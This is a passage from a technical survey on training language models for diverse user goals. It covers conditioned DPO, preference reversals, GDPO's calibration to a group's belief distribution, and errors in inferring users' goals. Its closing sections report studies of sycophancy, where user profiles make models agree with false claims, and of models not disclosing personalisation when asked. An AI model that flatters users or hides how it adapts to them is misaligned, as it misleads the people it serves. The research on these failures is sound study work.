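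Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in several ways, using the same data budget each time. The table shows how often the trained model's images scored higher than the original model's on automatic scoring models. The average covers six scoring models, four of which also supplied training labels. The last two columns show the other two, ImageReward and MPS.

| Training | Average | ImageReward | MPS |
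|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 59.0% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts only | 78.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 77.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% |

Training on conflicting pairs made ordinary DPO worse, but MCDPO trained only on these pairs scored 77.0%, about 10 points above DPO trained on random pairs. It reached that score when conditioned on winning on every criterion at once, a combination that never occurred in its training data. Its lead is smaller on MPS than on the average score, but it still leads on both independent measures.

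Separating the criteria accounts for only part of this lead. A version of the method conditioned only on the human choice already averaged 73.5%, and just discarding the conflicting pairs brought ordinary DPO to 78.7%. Discarding them works for images because most people want a picture that is both beautiful and faithful to the prompt. But when users have different goals, it would remove exactly the questions on which the minority needs a different answer.

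### Training on both sides of a value conflict

The fourth construction comes closest to human goals. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset from 4,652 everyday decisions. Each has between two and five options, and each option reflects one side of a conflict:

- taking risks or avoiding them
- competing or collaborating
- immediate or delayed gratification
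- intuitive or analytical decisions

GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and labelled the options. It was instructed to make every option reasonable and not to name the preference in the question. Human annotators checked 200 scenarios and agreed with about 98% of the labels.

For each scenario $x$, paired fine-tuning uses one preference $p^+$ with a matching answer $y^+$ and the opposite preference $p^-$ with its own answer $y^-$. It minimises

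$$-\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p^+) \;-\; \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p^-),$$

where the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ control how much each side counts. Unlike DPO, this loss uses no rejected response and no reference model. Both sides contribute to the same update. If the model trained on one side first, that step would change the gradient for the other, and the result would depend on the order.

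In the main test, the model received a preference and had to pick an option that matched it. Each table cell gives the accuracy for one side of the conflicts, then for the other.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% / 63.5% | 57.9% / 74.1% | 48.3% / 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the first side only | 85.3% / 35.3% | 70.4% / 58.7% | 94.2% / 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on both sides | 85.1% / 74.2% | 52.1% / 67.5% | 90.1% / 83.1% |
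| DPO on both sides | 77.8% / 73.9% | 72.2% / 74.4% | 88.5% / 85.5% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 88.3% / 81.8% | 77.5% / 72.4% | 91.7% / 86.0% |

The second row shows the results when the goal never varies in training. The smallest model learned to choose the first side's options even when prompted to do the opposite, which cut its accuracy on the second side from 63.5% to 35.3%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same problem, but less severely. Llama improved on both sides, so some models can learn to follow a preference from one-sided data.

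Data from both sides also solved most of the problem when used with DPO, whose average accuracy on the two larger models was within 2 points of paired fine-tuning's. Putting both sides in the same update seems to help too, but less consistently. On a second dataset, about behaviours such as flattery, paired fine-tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on both sides tied at 96.67% with Llama. The abstract gives 44.76% as the improvement in alignment with individual users, but in the results it is the smallest model's absolute accuracy on a harder version of the test.

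Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that training on two opposite preferences also helps with mixed ones, because any preference on the line between the two is at most half their distance from the nearer one. This would be true of any training that covers both ends, whether or not they appear in the same update. Training on one conflict transferred poorly to the others. A model trained on 1,000 examples about risk, for instance, did best on risk, while training on several conflicts gave more balanced results.

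### From synthetic reversals to human goals

Reversals work for the same reason whether $z$ is a score, an image quality or a user's goal. If the same two responses appear with opposite winners, a model can reduce the loss only by using $z$. GDPO's pairs of responses with different beliefs can also contain reversals.

Labels are harder to get for human goals than for target scores. Software can work out from the scores which response wins under any target, but somebody has to judge the same two responses from the point of view of each human goal. A language model can do this, as one did for RPR and the value conflicts, but its labels reflect its prediction of what people with that goal would want. Some of the synthetic goals are also unrealistic, since no user wants a response that scores 8 when a 9 is available, or an image that loses on every criterion.

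Reversals are hard to identify among real choices because most disagreements may be noise. If one user from each group labels every pair in the earlier dataset, where 5% of questions are contested, the two users disagree on 82% of the contested pairs. They also disagree on 18% of the uncontested pairs, because each user departs from their usual preference one time in ten. Uncontested pairs are so much more common that only about 19% of all disagreements concern contested questions.

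Repeated labels help a lot. If three users from each of two groups label every pair, and we keep only the pairs on which each group is unanimous and the groups disagree, about 95% of the remaining disagreements are genuine. This requires six labels per pair and leaves under 3% of the original dataset.

A training set also needs pairs with the same winner under each goal, such as a correct answer and a version of it with a mistake. Users want the arithmetic in an answer about mortgages to be right whatever their goal, but if the winner of every pair reverses when the goal changes, the training signal for qualities that are good under both goals cancels out. Pitis and colleagues included 13,333 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs in their training data, with general contexts such as "Overall quality".

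### Checking with swapped goals

Checking whether the model ranks the same pair differently under two goals is a more direct test than swapping goals between users at random. It requires held-out pairs with a known winner under each goal. For each pair, the developer computes the margins $M_\theta(z_1)$ and $M_\theta(z_2)$, both measured in favour of the same response. The ranking flips if the margins have opposite signs.

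When the goal changes, an evaluation should count ranking flips separately for pairs whose correct winner changes and pairs whose correct winner stays the same. The model's ranking should flip in the right direction on the first kind and stay the same on the second. A model that doesn't use the goal never flips its ranking, and one that flips it 60% of the time on both kinds is responding to the change in text rather than to what the goal implies. Another useful test is to reword a goal without changing its meaning, which should leave every ranking unchanged.

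Accuracy alone may not show how often a model ignores the goal. Let $b$ be the share of reversals that the model ranks correctly under both goals and $w$ the share it ranks wrongly under both. On the rest, it gives the same ranking under both goals and is right once, so its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - w)$. Before training on reversals, the Mistral model was about 75% accurate on the RPR scenarios, which could mean that it used the context correctly on half of the reversals and ignored it on the other half. After training, it was 96% accurate, so it ranked at least 92% of the reversals correctly under both.

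If the winners come from single choices by real users, even a perfect model will appear to make mistakes. In the 70/30 example, one choice from each group matches both groups' true preferences only 81% of the time, so the check needs repeated labels as well.

Pitis and colleagues ran a stricter version of the swap. They took 1,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and instructed each model to give poor responses higher ratings. The table shows how often the models agreed with the original human choices. The last column shows what the agreement would have been if every ranking had flipped.

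| Model | No added context | Told to prefer poor responses | If every ranking flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 70.6% | 61.8% | 29.4% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| The same after training on RPR | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |

Training on reversals made the Mistral model more responsive to the instruction, but the model was still far from following it consistently. It had scored almost perfectly on reversals like those in its training, so a swap check should include goals of a kind absent from training. Even without this training, the larger models did better. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

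A model can rank two given responses correctly and still write much the same answer under every goal. Steerability benchmarks therefore test what the model writes, and developers can do the same by generating responses under each goal and comparing them. Jang and colleagues did this with their image model, asking it to favour either fit to the prompt or aesthetics. When they switched the goal from fit to aesthetics, the win rate for aesthetics rose from 76.5% to 95.8% and the win rate for fit fell from 59.0% to 49.3%.

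## Training on a group's distribution of beliefs

A conditioned model can write a different answer for each goal, but it needs a goal as input. GDPO takes its goals from a group of people. The model first predicts a belief, with a probability that should match the share of the group that holds it, and then writes a response that expresses that belief.

### Predicting a belief, then a response

The goal variable $z$ is now a belief $b$, which the model writes as a token before its response. The probability of a response is a sum over the possible beliefs:

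$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x,b).$$

The first factor is how often the model predicts a belief, and the second is how likely a response is, given that belief. Any model that writes a belief before its response satisfies this equation. GDPO adds a separate loss to train each factor.

The calibration loss trains the first factor. If $p^*(b \mid x)$ is the share of the group who hold belief $b$, the loss is

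$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} = -\sum_b p^*(b \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(b \mid x).$$

This is a cross-entropy. It differs from the KL divergence between the two distributions only by the entropy of $p^*$, which training cannot change, so both have the same gradient. The gradient with respect to the model's logit for each belief token $b$ is $\pi_\theta(b \mid x) - p^*(b \mid x)$. Training therefore raises the probability of beliefs that the model predicts too rarely, lowers the probability of those it predicts too often, and settles where the two distributions agree. The loss does not contain $\beta$, so training does not amplify a modest majority into near certainty the way pooled DPO does.

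The second factor gets the conditioned DPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log \sigma(M_\theta(b_c))$, where $M_\theta(b_c)$ is the reward margin under the chosen response's belief $b_c$.

GDPO minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over the training data.

The model samples a belief token according to the probabilities it computes, then continues from that token to write the response. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that always takes the most probable belief. On a question that splits the group 70% to 30%, this variant gives everyone the majority's answer, so the responses don't reflect the split even when the model's probabilities do. A low sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, also overrepresents the majority, but to a lesser degree. At a temperature of 0.5, shares of 70% and 30% become 84% and 16%.

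### From belief shares to a training pair

In their slides on GDPO, Yao and colleagues use the question about whether the availability of overseas products is good or bad for the country. Half of the group answer "very good", 30% "somewhat good", 10% "somewhat bad" and 10% "very bad". These shares are the target $p^*$. A model that started with a probability of 0.25 for each answer would have gradients of −0.25, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, so the first update would mostly raise the probability of "very good" and lower the probabilities of the two negative answers.

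The slides also give two responses. One mentions pros and cons and the need to support the local economy, and expresses the belief "somewhat bad". The other calls a wide choice of products a sign of growth and expresses "somewhat good". They can form two preference pairs:

| Belief given to the model | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat bad | Pros and cons, support the local economy | A sign of growth |
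| Somewhat good | A sign of growth | Pros and cons, support the local economy |

This is a preference reversal, so the model can satisfy both pairs only by using the belief.

Pooled DPO would do badly on such data even if it started from a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose each belief has one typical response, which appears as the chosen response in proportion to the belief's share $p_i$, and the rejected response comes at random from people with a different belief. The response for belief $i$ is then chosen over the response for belief $j$ with odds of $(1-p_j)/(1-p_i)$. A single Bradley-Terry reward of $r_i = -\log(1-p_i)$ fits these odds exactly, and DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives the following result.

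| Belief | Group and reference model | Pooled DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 50% | 97.9% | 50% |
| Somewhat good | 30% | 2.0% | 30% |
| Somewhat bad | 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| Very bad | 10% | 0.05% | 10% |

The last column assumes that training reaches the minimum of the calibration loss.

### Survey dialogues and film reviews

The first of GDPO's two experiments uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Yao and colleagues turned questions into synthetic dialogues for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The second experiment uses real film reviews from Amazon and treats the rating as the belief. Reviews are convenient because the reviewers have already rated the films themselves, whereas the survey experiment needed a language model to write what someone with each opinion might say.

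Four metrics cover the two predictions:

- **JSD** compares the model's distribution of beliefs with the target for each question. It is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, and is zero when they are identical.
- **CBC** is how often the belief token agrees with the short description after it.
- **BPC** is how often the response expresses the predicted belief, according to a language model.
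- **RS** is the similarity between the response and a reference text with the same opinion. It is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning.

The table gives the JSD for the United States, where lower is better.

| Training | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| DPO | 0.385 | 0.352 |
| GDPO | 0.188 | 0.068 |

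DPO moved both models further from the target than supervised fine-tuning did, consistent with the calculation above. GDPO reduced the distance relative to supervised fine-tuning by 28% on GPT-2 Large and 44% on Pythia. Supervised fine-tuning is a strong baseline here because it trains the model to predict the tokens in its data, so if the data contain each belief in the right proportion, its loss has the same minimum as the calibration loss. Part of GDPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from keeping a distribution the model may already have learned.

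GDPO did better on BPC than the other training methods in all three countries. GPT-4o, which had none of this training, still beat GPT-2 Large with GDPO on this metric for Pakistan and South Africa. The judge was GPT-4o according to the main text and GPT-4o mini according to an appendix, so it may have favoured the style of its own model family. On Pythia, GDPO came second in RS for South Africa, scoring 0.536 against 0.549 for in-context fine-tuning, which trains the model with examples in its prompt.

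The extra loss adds little training time. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took 15.48 minutes with GDPO and 13.3 with DPO, an increase of 16%. On the film reviews, GDPO also moved closer to the target during training, while DPO did not. Yao and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers.

JSD and BPC have to be read together, because the belief tokens can be well distributed even when the opinions in the responses are not. Suppose the tokens match the four shares in the example, but one response in five ignores its token and expresses the most common belief. The responses would then be 60% "very good" and only 8% "very bad". Neither metric measures how well the model argues for each opinion, since a response that only repeats its belief label would pass the BPC test.

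### Separating the two losses

Yao and colleagues also trained models with each loss alone. The calibration loss closed the gap to the target distribution, but the belief-conditioned loss did not. This fits the formulas, because the belief-conditioned loss takes the belief as given and so has no term for how often the model should predict it. It can change those predictions only through the weights that the two tasks share.

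Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar method on newer models. Their targets are not beliefs but the distributions of gender, race and sentiment in answers about 39 occupations. A token for the attribute takes the place of the belief token, and a KL loss calibrates it. For the text after it they use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that judges each response as desirable or undesirable without pairing it with another. If $R$ is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, the loss is

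$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(R - z_0)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - R)\big)$$

for a desirable or an undesirable response respectively, with equal weights for the two. The reference point $z_0$ is the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model. Yao and colleagues had given a formula for combining GDPO with KTO but no results, so this work is the closest thing to a test of that extension.

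The table shows the average absolute difference between an attribute's target share and its share in 100 answers, averaged over six tasks. The last three rows are averages of the published ablation results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Calibration and KTO | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| KTO without calibration | 0.26 | 0.19 |
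| Calibration without KTO | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Calibration and DPO | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The ablation is consistent with Yao and colleagues' claim that calibration accounts for most of the improvement. On two Llama 3 models, the full method again came closer to the target than supervised fine-tuning (0.116 against 0.131 with 8 billion parameters, and 0.103 against 0.142 with 1 billion). Writing the target percentages into the prompt did not reliably help, and on all four models the average error was higher than with no instruction.

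DPO failed even when the target was an equal number of men and women. Its error was 0.50 on every model, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as convergence on one gender. Half of the pairs should favour each answer, so the best margin is zero and there is no majority to cause this convergence. A likely reason is that small errors in the margin have large effects. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a balanced reference model, a margin of 0.3 gives one gender 95% of the answers.

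The last row of the table looks bad for GDPO, which also combines calibration with DPO. On both models, adding DPO gave a worse result than leaving out the preference loss altogether. Jiang and colleagues think that DPO's pressure to widen every margin disrupts the calibration. Their pairs differ from GDPO's in a way that matters here, though. They score each response together with its own attribute token $\tau$, and the log-ratio of such a sequence splits into

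$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,\tau)}.$$

The first term puts the token itself into the preference loss. DPO then pushes the model towards the more common token, while the calibration loss pushes it to keep the tokens in proportion. GDPO scores both responses under the same given belief, so its preference loss has no such term. The ablation is therefore a reason for caution about including the token in the pair, but it does not show that GDPO itself would be unstable on these models.

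Jiang and colleagues also asked the model for whole stories about a day in someone's working life. Their method still brought the sentiment of the stories closer to the target, but it had almost no effect on the characters' gender. They suggest that the model's associations between occupations and gender become harder to override in longer texts. An opinion is probably more like sentiment than a character's gender, because it affects the whole response. However, GDPO's experiments don't establish how long a belief token continues to influence the text.

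The belief-conditioned loss is meant to teach the model to express views it would otherwise rarely express, and a measure of distributions can miss whether it does. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against duty to one's group. The trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. The models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, and worse at recognising which answer represented that side. Some extra training in recognition raised Llama's ability to follow either side from near zero to over 90%, while its ordinary answers stayed mostly on the trained side. How often a model expresses a view is thus partly separate from how well it can express that view on request, so a developer who wants both needs to train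 and test both.

### What the pairs teach about quality

In GDPO, the chosen response is the one that expresses the given belief, whereas in ordinary preference data it is the one somebody liked better. The GDPO loss therefore favours a muddled response that expresses the belief over a clear, well-argued one that expresses another.

The chosen and rejected responses always come from different beliefs, so no pair compares two responses with the same belief. If the sampling is random, a clear response and a muddled one from the same belief are equally likely to be chosen and equally likely to be rejected, so the pairs don't systematically favour clarity. The quality of the trained model's responses therefore has to come from the reference model and the supervised fine-tuning before it. This may have mattered little in the experiment, because the survey responses were generated by a language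 model and were probably all fluent, but it could matter a great deal with responses of uneven quality.

A developer could remedy this without changing the loss by adding pairs in which both responses express the same belief but one argues for it better. The belief would again be the same on both sides, so the partition functions would still cancel. These pairs would correspond to the ordinary quality comparisons that Pitis and colleagues mixed into their reversal data, but Yao and colleagues did not include any.

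Dierking and colleagues propose a different objective, which keeps the reward for good responses separate from the distribution of views. They start from ordinary RLHF and add a penalty when the model's mix of perspectives departs from a target $q$ that the developer has chosen. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ is how often the best RLHF model would express perspective $s$, the best model under the new objective expresses it with a probability proportional to

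$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Within each perspective, the responses keep the relative probabilities they had under RLHF, so a good argument for a minority view stays more likely than a bad one.

In the 70/30 example, training without the penalty gives A with odds of about 760 to 1. With a target of 70% for A, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 still leaves A at 98%. At 0.9 its share falls to 81%, and at 1 it reaches the target. A moderate penalty therefore has little effect when the reward has made one view nearly certain. Dierking and colleagues point out that GDPO has no comparable setting for balancing reward against the distribution.

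The practical version of the method samples responses during training and has a language model rate the view each one expresses, so the training data needs no belief labels. It pools these ratings over all prompts that concern a given conflict of values. In two preliminary trials on a Llama 3 model, it raised the reward on one conflict while moving the views expressed on another closer to their target. The reward in these trials was for taking a particular side, so they do not yet show that the method preserves quality in the usual sense.

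### Matching a group and serving a person

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for a model handling disagreement. It can present the range of views (Overton pluralism), follow whichever view it is given (steerable pluralism), or express each view as often as a population does (distributional pluralism). GDPO's calibration loss serves the third aim. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines distributional pluralism to mean that an opinion held by 70% of the population should appear in 70% of the model's answers.

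A person who asks a question gets only one of those answers. The table shows how often users in the 70/30 example receive the response their group prefers. The GDPO figures are based on the assumptions that the belief shares are 70% and 30% and that every response expresses its belief.

| Method | Majority user | Minority user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% |
| GDPO, belief drawn from the group's shares | 70% | 30% | 58% |
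| Conditioned model that knows the user's group | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The draw helps the minority, but it lowers the overall rate of fitting answers from 70% to 58%, because it also gives the minority's answer to people in the majority. Someone whose view has a share of $p$ gets a fitting answer with probability $p$, so the smallest groups still do worst. In the survey question with four answers, a person who thinks overseas products are very bad for the country would hear that opinion one time in ten. All of this can happen even when the JSD is zero, its best possible value.

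Distributional matching makes more sense when answers matter in aggregate. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey wants the right totals, and a developer may object to a widely used model giving millions of people the same side of a contested question. Dierking and colleagues argue that in deployment it is usually enough for views to appear in the right proportions across many prompts, and that the model need not change its answer each time someone repeats a question.

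The method also involves choosing a group. GDPO uses national survey targets, but a model can match a national total while misrepresenting groups within the country, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two cancelling errors. Targets for smaller groups could reveal such errors, but each share would be estimated from fewer answers. In a simple random sample, a share of 10% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 respondents and 3 points with 100. A model calibrated to the smaller sample would partly reproduce its sampling error.

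The 2026 paper *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* argues that even a close fit to a group's opinions does not show whether the alignment procedure served the group well. It argues that evaluations should also report how much each group gains and what else changes in the process. GDPO's comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative about gains than its JSD alone, but an average over questions can't show whether every subgroup improved.

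A group's distribution of beliefs is not necessarily the right training target. Jiang and colleagues note that reproducing real-world statistics accurately is useful in some applications but can reinforce inequities in others. Some survey answers about beliefs express values and others are false, but the calibration loss trains the model to match the share of people who gave each answer in both cases.

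### The need for belief labels

GDPO requires a belief label for every response and the share of the group that holds each belief. Survey answers and film ratings provide both, so they make good test cases, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that many real preference datasets do not state beliefs. Extracting beliefs from existing pairs, as they tried on HH-RLHF, may get around this limit. Jiang and colleagues' method has the same requirement, which they met by generating responses in the target proportions.

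*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) criticises GDPO and similar methods for generally relying on explicit groups, and proposes inferring the population's distribution from pairwise choices alone. This would make ordinary preference data usable, but it would have to get round Shirali and colleagues' result that anonymous pairs do not reveal how much users differ. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* calls the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that many distributions fit the same choices, and picks among them by requiring the policy to meet conditions such as proportionality. The answer then depends on those conditions as well as on the data, whereas GDPO can take its shares directly from a survey.

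Few other studies help show how general GDPO's results are. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that researchers often measured the mismatch between models and human values but seldom trained a model's output distribution to remove it. The best sign that calibration transfers to new cases comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested their models on occupations absent from training. Their method had a lower error than supervised fine-tuning on all four models when the targets were real-world distributions. When the target was equal shares, it did better on the two Qwen models but worse on the two Llama models.

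## Supplying the goal in use, and handling a wrong or missing one

Every preference pair in training comes with a goal variable $z$, but most users type a question without stating their goals or beliefs. The developer therefore has to decide what to give the model as $z$. Because a conditioned model acts on whatever $z$ it receives, a wrong goal can serve a user worse than no goal.

### Where the goal can come from

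The developer can ask users about their goals. Users know things about themselves that no profile contains, and they can correct a misunderstanding. A question about the decision at hand, such as whether someone mainly wants to be free of debt or to build wealth, also avoids the vagueness of PRISM's general statements. But questions interrupt users, who may resent them if they come often.

Reading the goal from earlier conversations or a stored profile takes no effort from the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for political views. Over two weeks, 38 US college students sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each. Two models then described each student's political views from these conversations. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet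 4's in 45%. The remaining cases include wrong guesses and refusals to guess, so this method can supply a wrong goal or none at all.

A-IPO infers the goal from the current prompt, so it works from the first message and requires no stored data. But two users who type the same question get the same $z$, so this method cannot separate the two groups in the 70/30 example. GDPO samples a belief from the group's distribution, which requires no information about the individual and still sometimes selects rare views.

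The last option is a default for users whose goal is unknown. It is predictable and protects privacy, but the model has to learn it. The developer can leave out $z$ for a random share of the training pairs, so that the model also learns a reward for when no goal is given. In the 70/30 example, this default is the majority's answer, as in pooled DPO. On contested questions, a developer may prefer a default that sets out both views or asks the user.

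### The cost of a wrong label

Let agreement be how often the model gives the response the user would have chosen. A conditioned model that knows the user's type reaches 0.9 in the 70/30 example. With the wrong type, it gives the other group's response and agrees with the user only 0.1 of the time. If the label is wrong with probability $e$ for both groups, the average is

$$0.9(1-e) + 0.1e = 0.9 - 0.8e.$$

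Pooled DPO, which gives practically everyone A, reaches an agreement of 0.66. The conditioned model still does better at an error rate of $e = 0.2$, with 0.74, but not at $e = 0.3$. The advantage ends at the minority's share because labelling everyone as majority is also wrong for 30% of users and reproduces the pooled model's answers. A belief drawn from the group's shares works like a label with an error rate of 0.42, which gives an agreement of 0.56.

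Conditioning shifts agreement from the majority to the minority, which the average doesn't show. At $e = 0.3$, it gives both groups an agreement of 0.66, whereas pooled DPO gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 0.1. A developer might accept a slightly lower average in return for this more even result. Measured by loss rather than average agreement, conditioning loses its advantage at a lower error rate, about 0.18, because a conditioned model predicts strong preferences, and these predictions are badly wrong when the label is wrong.

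These figures assume that the model learned from correct labels. If the training labels contain the same errors, the model learns to rely on them less. At $e = 0.3$, the users labelled as minority are made up of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ of the population who are in the minority and $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ who are in the majority. Half of these users want A and half want B, so the best margin for them is zero and the model favours neither.

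| Error rate | Agreement after training on correct labels | Margin for A, labelled majority, noisy training | Margin for A, labelled minority, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.85 | −1.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.53 | −0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

At 0.4, the model trained on noisy labels favours A for everyone, so its agreement stays at 0.66, while the model trained on correct labels falls to 0.58. The developer should therefore train on labels from the same source that will supply them in use. This protects average agreement but doesn't help the minority, who again get the majority's answer.

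The error rate depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues' intent classifier was right for 90% to 94% of test prompts, but a language model had written those prompts to contain clues to the intent. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini failed to describe the views of 29% of participants accurately. If an inference method guessed wrong for 29% of users in the 70/30 example, agreement would be 0.67, barely better than pooled DPO. Leaving the label blank in those cases, so that the model fell back on A, would raise agreement to 0.83, provided that blanks were equally common in both groups.

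Asking users about their type can also be worthwhile. With $e = 0.2$, an honest answer raises agreement by 0.16 on every later question of this kind. If answering is as much trouble as receiving one unsuitable response, the benefit outweighs the trouble after seven questions.

### Guessing culture from a name

Wang and colleagues motivate A-IPO with the question of which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. They say DPO misses the cultural context and gives the answer that suits the majority. A-IPO prompts a language model to pick out the drink, the name and the disease, and then to list religious, cultural or gender clues in the name. The sample output lists "Muslim" first. Presumably this should make the system less likely to name alcohol as the cause.

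Later prompts partly forbid this. One tells the model to mark guesses about religion as uncertain unless the question states the religion. Another tells it not to assert a religion from a name alone and to put medical evidence ahead of cultural assumptions. But "Muslim" can remain among the candidates the model uses to write its reasoning, so the guess can affect the answer without appearing in it. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong inferences about intent may amplify stereotypes.

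The question is also a poor case for conditioning. It is about Ali Khalid, who may not be the person asking, and the cause of his disease doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Alcohol and sugary drinks can both contribute to fatty liver disease, so an answer that mentions both is useful to any reader. Playing down alcohol because of his name could hide the real cause.

One argument for such guesses is that information about a group improves predictions on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. The profiles listed attributes such as age, education and continent, but no names. Each model then answered 55 survey questions as it expected the person to answer. For five of the seven models, the profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's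 real ones.

The researchers also measured how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. The table gives results for three models. In the dialogue conditions, the model received a synthetic conversation about careers or investment instead of the profile.

| | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, no information | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.599 |
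| Correlation, profile | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.550 |
| Correlation, career dialogue | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.593 |
| Correlation, investment dialogue | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.577 |
| Closer to the group, profile | 80.8% | 83.2% | 69.4% |
| Closer to the group, dialogue | 32.4% | 71.7% | 46.7% |

Zhong and colleagues compare these rates with a human baseline of about 50% and conclude that profiles make models stereotype. The baseline is less informative than it looks because it compares one member of a group with another, and either is equally likely to be closer to the group's typical answers. A model given only someone's group could sensibly predict the typical answers for every member, and its rate would be close to 100%. The high rates therefore partly reflect how little a profile reveals about an individual. A low rate also doesn't show that a model predicts an individual's answers well, because GPT-5.1's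 answers after a dialogue were further from the group's but also less accurate than with no information.

Acting on a sensible prediction can still do harm. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain name belong to the minority in the 70/30 example. Giving all of them B instead of A raises their average agreement from 0.42 to 0.58. But agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for the 40% who don't fit the pattern, and they may never learn why. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites evidence that language models do not disclose such adaptation when asked. A goal variable in plain text would at least let users see the assumption and change it.

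The risk also depends on what the model infers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) looks at questions such as whether 6 PM counts as afternoon or evening, where a wrong guess does little harm. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the conclusions depend on the cue, so experiments with explicit profiles cannot settle how models respond to names. For religion and similar traits, the cautious rule is to leave $z$ empty until the user mentions the trait and it matters to the question.

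### Telling users what they already believe

A correct goal variable can also cause harm. A model that has information about users' beliefs can more easily be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users when it should not.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented persona. The grading separates factual claims, which can be false or unsupported, from claims based on values or religion, which have no empirical answer. Agreement counts as a failure only if the claim calls for correction. The table shows how the failure rate changed when the researchers put extra context before the message. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens.

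| Context before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching persona | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the persona's conversations | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then conversations about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Persona conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different persona | little change |
| Conversations about maths, science and coding only | −1.45 |

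The matching profile caused the most harm and the wrong one caused very little, so a more accurate $z$ would not solve this problem. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in political explanations, which moved towards the user's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

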